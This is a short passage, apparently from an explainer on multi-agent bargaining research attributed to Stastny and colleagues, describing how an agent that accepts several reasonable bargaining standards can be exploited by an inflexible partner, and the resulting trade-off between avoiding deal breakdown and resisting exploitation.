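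An agent that is flexible within the reasonable range can still be exploited. If it accepts either the largest total or a more equal division, it will end up with the equal one whenever its partner accepts nothing else. In the bargain with the 60-point limit, a flexible A gets 37.5 points from an inflexible B. That is better for A than no deal, but if B knows A is flexible, B has a reason to insist on whichever standard gives B the most. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between avoiding breakdown and resisting exploitation as fundamental. Their agents knew each other's payoffs exactly. Without that knowledge, agents would find it even harder to tell a different standard from a greedy demand.
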